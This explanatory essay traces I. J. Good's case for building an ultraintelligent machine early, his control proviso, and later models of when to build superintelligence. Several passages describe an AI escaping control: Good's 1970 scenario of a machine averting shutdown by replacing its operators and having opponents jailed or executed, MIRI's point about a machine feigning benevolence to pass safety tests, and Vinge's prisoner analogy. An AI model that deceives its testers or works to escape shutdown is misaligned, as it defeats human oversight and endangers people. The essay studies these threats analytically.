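Starting this research sooner could give people more time to adapt, but only if it speeds up the weak machines more than the powerful ones. If the first useful machines would otherwise appear in 1978 and the exceedingly good ones in 1980, people would have two years to adapt. If the research produces modestly useful programs by 1965 and brings the exceedingly good machines forward only to 1977, people would have twelve years, even though the most dangerous machines would arrive three years sooner. But if it brought the exceedingly good machines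 forward to 1966, people would have one year, a possibility Good did not discuss.

Safety was therefore one of Good's early reasons for starting soon. In 1959 he wanted people to begin early with weak machines so that powerful ones would not take them by surprise, whereas in 1965 he wanted the most powerful machine to come early. He did not repeat the 1959 argument when he discussed ultraintelligent machines in 1965, although he still seems to have expected a short transition from weaker machines to powerful ones. He had argued against Bowden that a machine as clever as a person could become ultraintelligent at twice the cost. If so, its builders might have little time to practise controlling a machine no cleverer than themselves.

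### The control proviso

Two pages after the survival claim, Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided "the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that it was curious how seldom anyone made "this point" outside science fiction. By "this point" he could have meant the intelligence explosion, the need for control, or both.

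Good attached the condition to the phrase "last invention", not directly to survival. On a narrow reading, he meant only that a way of controlling the machine is itself an invention, which people would still have to make if the machine did not supply it. Barrat thinks Good doubted that people would know how to control the machine at all, so that it would have to tell them. This seems right, because nobody needs to be told what they already know. Barrat's reading also makes the condition more worrying, since people would have to build the machine before they knew how to control it.

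Many writers leave out Good's proviso that the machine be docile. MIRI ends its quotation just before the proviso, although the institute exists largely because a machine might not be docile. Awret does the same in *Introduction*. Gray (2023) also stops there in *The human era is ending*, an essay for the *New Statesman*, but he quotes the survival claim, so his readers get Good's urgency without his warning. Vinge keeps the proviso in *Technological Singularity* but omits the survival claim.

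Good himself left the proviso out of his conclusions, where he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". A reader of only the first and last parts of the paper would not learn that control was a problem.

### The association Good proposed in 1970

Five years later, in a 1970 article on the social effects of computers, Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. The passages lukeprog quotes show that this was his main reason for raising the subject. He argued that even if the machine had only a small chance of arriving soon, its effects, "good or bad", would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980. Since he had predicted that the machine would probably arrive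 by 2000, this would have left up to twenty years to put the safeguards in place.

Good also explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend paying its operators well and choosing older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, leaving nobody to turn it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", "if possible, just as we should with politicians".

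Good was less horrified by human extinction than most people who warn of it. He wrote that if machines took over and people died out, the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way. But if the machines were not conscious, nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero. He still thought it preferable to many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he put their utility below zero. Extinction would still be a great loss on his view, because a happy human future would have a utility far above zero.

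No such association seems to have existed by 1980. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, to speed up the development of artificial intelligence, and turned to safety within a few years. *The last invention*, a post on the writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, noted the founding of another such body, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, more than forty years after Good's article.

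### Three readings

The survival claim and the control proviso are compatible. Humanity may need a machine that could destroy it, just as a patient may need an operation that could kill him. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz expressed both ideas in one sentence, which lukeprog quotes. He wrote that human survival "may depend" on building the machine early, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant.

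Good's call for speed conflicts with his warnings about control because making a machine docile might take years of research, and anyone who thinks survival depends on having the machine early has a reason to cut that research short. Good never said how much delay he would accept for the sake of control. There are three plausible explanations for why he called for speed and warned about control in the same paper.

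Good may have assumed that someone would solve the problem of control. Rough Type reads him this way, calling the proviso "a quick aside" and maintaining that Good did not think the dark outcome likely. The conclusions of the 1965 paper support this reading, since they omit the proviso. Good also wrote that the machine "will" give humanity a good chance of surviving, without adding "if we can control it". He may also have thought that the machine would become docile through its education. He expected an instructor to teach it much as one teaches a child, and "docile" once meant "easy to teach".

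But if Good had taken control for granted, he would not have said, in the paragraph where he put a price on the machine, that it was uncertain whether its value was positive or negative. His words "if possible" in 1970 also suggest that he doubted whether people could monitor a machine's motives. Rough Type cites no passage in which Good called the bad outcome unlikely, and Good gave no probability for it in the lecture, the 1965 paper's discussion of the machine or the passages that lukeprog quotes from 1970.

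Alternatively, Good may have accepted the machine as a gamble because he thought humanity's prospects were worse without it. This would explain how he could write both that survival depended on the machine and that its value might be negative. It would also fit his view, as a statistician, that rational people should maximise expected utility. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this kind of argument in a 1988 book quoted by lukeprog. Moravec granted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but thought people had little choice but to build them. He believed that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike sooner or later, and that a culture that grew fast enough had a chance of surviving them all.

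Someone who knowingly gambles compares his odds if he plays with his odds if he doesn't. Moravec compared the danger of building ultraintelligent machines with the danger of not building them, but Good never did. Someone could use what he wrote to make a good argument for taking the gamble, but there is little sign that he made that argument himself.

The texts best support a simpler explanation, that Good saw the conflict and left it unresolved. He put the survival claim and the proviso in different sections and did not connect them. He mentioned that humanity might become redundant, asked in the same sentence whether a machine could feel pain, and soon moved on to the cost of artificial neurons. His paper was mainly about the brain, so he had little reason to settle the matter there. Five years later he asked for an association to discuss safeguards, which suggests that he thought the problem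 was still open.

This explanation is consistent with Good being somewhat optimistic. He probably expected things to go well when he wrote the opening sentence and the conclusions, and was more doubtful when he thought specifically about control. Such shifts are common in speculative writing, but this one matters because the sentence about survival is a call to act. People who followed it in 1965 would have had no guidance on what to do if the machine was ready before the safeguards were.

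### Can the machine explain its own control?

Good's proviso looks circular. People can trust the machine's advice about control only if it is already docile, because otherwise it could give them false instructions. But if it is docile, they seem not to need the advice.

One can defend Good by distinguishing a machine's docility now from control over it later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast while he can still be trusted, before the song makes him dangerous. Similarly, a machine that people had taught to be helpful might tell them how to restrain it before it improved itself, or how to restrain the cleverer machines it was about to design. Good expected machines to design all the later machines, so the first one would be the natural source of such advice. On this view, the proviso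 doesn't require full control at the start, only a machine docile "enough" to give honest answers for a while.

The machine might also find a method of control that people could not have invented but could check. Suppose they think it as likely as not that the machine is docile. A docile machine would give them a sound method, and one that was not would give them a trap. If they cannot tell a sound method from a trap, the chance that the method is sound stays at 50 per cent, and the circle is complete. But if their tests would expose nine traps in ten and pass every sound method, the chance that a method is sound once it has passed is

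0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91,

or about 91 per cent. Passing the tests is evidence with a Bayes factor of 10, and it does not depend on trusting the machine.

The outcome then depends on how good the tests are. MIRI points out that a machine with almost any aim could do better by pretending to be benevolent until it was powerful, which would make safety testing very hard. If the machine can design a trap that passes every test, the Bayes factor falls to 1, and passing gives no evidence of safety. MIRI also doubts that people can restrain such a machine with their own rules or filters, because it would be cleverer than they are. This objection is also a reason to want the machine's help, as Good did.

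In a 1993 passage that lukeprog quotes, Vinge illustrated how hard it would be to confine a much faster mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoners. Given years of their own time, Vinge argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

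Good's story about the power switch is an example of such advice. The machine escapes control by making recommendations about who should control it, and the early ones, such as paying its operators well, sound reasonable. In 1965 Good had hoped that people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but by 1970 he had described how they might lose control by following its advice.

The intelligence explosion makes the problem harder because control has to last through every generation of machines. If each docile machine had a 99 per cent chance of producing a docile successor, and these chances were independent, the hundredth successor would be docile with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A docile machine might do better than 99 per cent, since it would be more skilled than people at designing docile successors. But a single failure would end human control, and later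 machines might not try to restore it.

In a 1982 paper, which lukeprog also quotes, Good returned to the idea of building the machine first and asking it questions afterwards. He observed that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems, and wondered whether people had to solve them before they could design an ethical machine. He wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to produce an ultraintelligent machine and then have it solve them. Its solutions would be even harder to check than a method of control, because engineers can at least test a control such as a lock, while philosophers do not agree on how to recognise a correct theory of ethics.

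### The 1998 note

Good partly retracted the survival claim in his 1998 autobiographical note, which he wrote in the third person. After quoting his opening sentence, he wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and added that we are lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the award ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who published the passage in his 2013 book.

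In the note, Good withdrew the premise that the machine is less dangerous than the threat it removes. He did not withdraw the premise that people can build it, or say that nuclear war had stopped being a threat. Gray supposes that Good changed his mind because machines would rewrite their own programs and escape the rules meant to keep them friendly, but the only reason Good gave in the passage was competition between countries. On that view, even a sound method of control might not help, because a country that stopped to apply it could fall behind one that did not. Good wrote only that he "suspects" this, and he may have been half joking about the lemmings. Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper as a technical report in March 2005 with the survival claim unchanged, but a reprint is little evidence that he had changed his mind again.

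## When building sooner improves the odds of survival

Good's opening sentence raises a question that still applies after the Cold War. When should people build a machine that could end humanity's other dangers but might itself destroy humanity? Until they build it, they face the background risk from those other dangers. Preparing during the wait may reduce the machine risk they face once they build it.

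### The model

Suppose people build the machine after *t* years. Humanity must first last that long, and the machine must then turn out to be safe. If background risk is a constant *h* per year and machine risk at year *t* is *r*(*t*), the chance of both is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

The first factor shrinks the longer people wait, and the second grows if preparation makes the machine safer. To find the best moment, take the logarithm of *S* and ask whether it is still rising. It rises as long as

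−*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) > *h*,

where −*r*′(*t*) is the speed at which machine risk is falling. In words, people should wait while machine risk, relative to the chance of a safe outcome, falls faster each year than *h*. Suppose a machine built now would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and another year of preparation would make it 51 per cent. That improves humanity's chances by a fiftieth, or 2 per cent, so the year is worth waiting if background risk is below 2 per cent. If the machine were already 90 per cent safe, the same one-point gain would justify waiting only if background risk were below about 1.1 per cent.

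In the model, a background risk that never falls is certain to destroy humanity eventually, so even a machine with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone would be better than no machine. On these assumptions, survival strictly depends on the machine, as Good claimed. But the model doesn't establish that people should build it early, because that depends on how quickly preparation reduces the risk from the machine.

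### A worked example

If *r*(*t*) = 0.5 × e^(−*t*/20), a machine built today would have a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and preparation would halve the risk about every 14 years. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. With them, the rule is to wait until machine risk has fallen to 20*h* / (1 + 20*h*).

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Machine risk when built | Chance of survival |
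|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | none | 50% | 50% or less before any delay in building, 50% if built at once |
| 1% | 22 years | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 65 years | 2% | 92% |

In the first row, any delay lowers the chance of survival below 50 per cent. On these figures, Good's sentence justifies building at once only if the yearly risk of extinction, not merely of war, was at least 5 per cent. With Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war, one in a thousand per century, the chance of survival is highest after a wait of more than 150 years.

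The best wait is longer when preparation proceeds at a moderate speed than when it proceeds quickly or very slowly. With background risk at 1 per cent, the best wait is 12 years if preparation halves machine risk every three and a half years, 22 years if halving takes 14 years, and zero if it takes 70. Fast preparation removes most of the machine risk early, and very slow preparation reduces it too little to justify the danger of waiting.

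A desperate situation does not always justify building sooner either. Suppose background risk is 5 per cent a year but a machine built today would have a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. Building it now would give humanity a 5 per cent chance of survival. Waiting 13 years would raise that to 26 per cent, even though humanity would have an almost even chance of perishing in the meantime.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence (roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine) tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the size of the AI risk isn't enough to settle the matter, because even a 50 per cent risk gives no reason to wait if it never falls.

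### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that a safe machine ends every other danger. But Good expected machines to create social problems as well as solve them, and governments may not take a machine's advice even when it is excellent. If the machine removes only part of the background risk, that part replaces *h* in the rule. Suppose it cuts a yearly risk of 1 per cent to half a per cent. The best wait then grows from 22 years to 34. Over the next century, building at once would be worse than never building, because humanity would have a 30 per cent chance of surviving with the machine and 37 per cent without it.

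It also assumes that people use the wait to prepare. Machine risk falls because researchers find ways to control the machine, so waiting alone does not reduce it. If humanity waits 22 years at a background risk of 1 per cent a year and nobody does the work, its chance of survival drops from 50 per cent to 40. The machine could also become more dangerous during the wait, and McAleese mentions war and a "hardware overhang" as possible causes. An overhang builds up when computers keep improving while work on the machine is paused, which makes progress more sudden when the work resumes. But McAleese also thinks that improving people's own mental abilities could reduce the risk.

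The assumption that a single builder decides when to build is probably the least realistic. With a background risk of 1 per cent again, suppose a careless rival will build in five years without preparing. If a careful builder waits for the ideal date, the rival finishes first and humanity's chance of survival is about 48 per cent. If the careful builder finishes just before the rival, the chance is 58 per cent. But the rival may believe that it is the careful one and try to finish earlier still. Each then brings the date forward until neither has time to prepare, which is the kind of competition that made Good doubt his claim in 1998. If both agreed to wait 22 years and did so, humanity's chance would be 67 per cent.

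Even a government building alone might choose the wrong date for humanity, because it cares about losing its own country as well as about extinction. If it puts the risk of losing the country at 1 per cent a year when the risk of extinction is only 0.1 per cent a year, it will want the machine after 22 years and accept a 17 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait 65 years, when that chance would be 2 per cent.

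### Risks of a state and risks of a step

The two factors in the model match a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. The risk from the nuclear standoff, for example, grows with every year it lasts. A step risk comes from making a particular change and ends when the change is complete. Hurrying reduces a state risk because it shortens the exposure, but it doesn't necessarily reduce a step risk. Bostrom gives the example of crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

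In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) worked out what follows if all the danger is state risk, so that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means less time at each dangerous level. If humanity has to pass through a century of 1 per cent yearly risk before reaching safety, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Moving twice as fast raises the chance to 61 per cent. Halting progress for good would eventually be fatal, because the risk would stay above zero for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

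This argument works only if society eventually becomes safe, and the second half of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper gives a reason to expect that it will. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. In the paper's formula, yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. They assume β is larger than α, so if a society kept its consumption fixed while technology advanced, its risk would fall towards zero. Under the best policy, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

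Aschenbrenner had put the conclusion more boldly in an earlier passage, quoted in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Of the later arguments, this comes closest to Good's. The post replies that the argument probably fails if the peak risk is high enough. Whether it fails depends on the time horizon. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.1 per cent a year if it stops where it is, but must survive ten years at 10 per cent a year to reach safety. Continuing gives it a 37 per cent chance of reaching safety, while stopping gives it a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, an advantage that disappears after a thousand. Good was concerned with indefinite survival, so on his terms humanity should continue.

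The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which technology raises the risk directly, withstands this objection. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the 2020 version written with advice from Trammell, concludes that other, equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn that version's main results. The review adds that much depends on which technologies people develop first, which a formula for overall growth cannot capture.

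Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speed is disastrous. Let the yearly risk be *A* / (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and the divisor represents safety measures that improve with time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as the 1.5th power, the chance is zero. Research on controlling an ultraintelligent machine could resemble these safety measures, because spending more on faster computers would not by itself speed up the work of finding out how to keep the machine docile.

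The risk of building the machine also comes mainly from the change itself. In slides for an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of this kind of risk, and say that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on such risks. If each new technology is a single dangerous experiment, doing it sooner leaves its danger unchanged. The abstract of their December 2025 version is still favourable to growth. They find that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, but this means that beyond some rate, going faster increases total risk.

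Survival is a stronger reason than wealth to build AI quickly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Good's argument avoids this problem because the benefit he claims for building early is also a better chance of survival.

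### Bostrom's case for people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom makes a case for speed that rests on ordinary death. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building at once therefore lengthens the average life as long as

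(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

Bostrom then lets preparation reduce the risk. If machine risk starts at *p* and falls at a rate *k* per year, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*k*) ln [ *p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). With the figures from the worked example, a starting risk of 50 per cent that halves every 14 years, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. The machine would then still have a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who cared only about extinction, and faced a background risk of 0.1 per cent, would wait 65 years. The difference arises because Bostrom's sum counts every death from old age as a cost of waiting, whereas the species can outlive all its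 present members.

Bostrom's argument differs from Good's, although both men want the machine soon. Good wrote of "the survival of man", and if that means the species, the death of individuals is not relevant to his claim. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside and might never do it. He also notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology found that even very long delays could be best if they lowered that risk and one counted future generations.

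In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects angrily that Bostrom leaves out future people, whom many of those alive today care about, and replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble. Bostrom could answer that, as he says himself, his calculation describes people's interests and prescribes no policy. But expected years of life are a doubtful measure even of those interests, since by the same calculation one should approve a plan to kill 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years.

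Bostrom's more elaborate model leads to more cautious advice. He expects researchers to make moderate progress on safety before the machine exists, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months once they can study it and use its help. Progress later slows as they run out of easier problems. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the machine is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. Good hoped for this rapid progress when he wanted the machine to tell people how to control it. Such progress depends on people being able to test the machine safely, and on builders being willing to hold back when rivals are close behind and the machine is already finished.

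Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, a military exemption might shift it into secret programmes, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban.

### From speed to delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued both for and against building superintelligence soon. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first wrote in 1996, he wanted people to reach superintelligence as soon as possible, and cited the number of people who die every day. MIRI, which he co-founded, began with the same aim. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom observes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

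Anyone who wants a delay of many generations must think either that the machine is very dangerous and the problem of control very hard, or that the background risk is tiny. In the worked example, with background risk at 0.1 per cent, raising the starting machine risk from 50 to 99 per cent lengthens the best wait only from 65 to 78 years. If preparation also worked five times as slowly, the best wait would be about 239 years.

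In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts the effects of AI, proposed a shorter delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause with cooperation between the United States and China. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that people who want the benefits of growth need to avoid the risks, a reason for delay that is compatible with wanting an ultraintelligent machine.

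In the worked example, delaying the machine from 2026 to 2040 would halve the risk it poses. Humanity's chance of survival would rise from 50 per cent to 65 per cent if the background risk is 1 per cent a year, and to 74 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent a year.

### Six weeks in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully people build it and isn't fixed, which implies that they can lower *r*. He calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he wants developers to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely.

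In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to guard the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway.

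Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a second measure that bears directly on the intelligence explosion. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself.

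In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

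These estimates measure time, whereas Amodei wanted to use the six weeks for work on security and alignment. That work could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. In the worked example, however, six weeks of preparation lowers a machine risk of 50 per cent by only about 0.3 of a percentage point, and two or three days lowers it by about 0.01 to 0.02 of a point.

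Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States could not wait that long alone because its lead over China is too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have American developers go on as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In the worked example, even a developer who used a full year's lead to prepare would reduce the machine risk only from 50 per cent to about 48.
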